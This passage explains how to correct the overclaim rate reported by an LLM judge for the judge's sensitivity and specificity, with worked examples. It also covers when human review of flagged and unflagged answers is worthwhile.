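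true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of overclaims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 at deciding whether two review comments were similar. If a judge with these error rates flagged 6% of answers as overclaims, the corrected rate would be (0.06 − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032), or 3.3%.

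The correction is unreliable when overclaims are rare. The specificity came from 94 pairs, of which GPT-5.4 got three wrong, so the interval for its false alarm rate is about 1% to 9%. False alarms alone could account for the whole 6%. A judge that misses most errors makes the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reported 6% overclaims with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 30%.

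People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer. To find missed overclaims, they also have to read answers that the judge did not flag. If they read 50 of these and found no overclaims, as many as 7% of the rest could still contain one. In a test with 200 untested claims, people may as well read all the answers and save the judge for larger tests or quick checks between updates.
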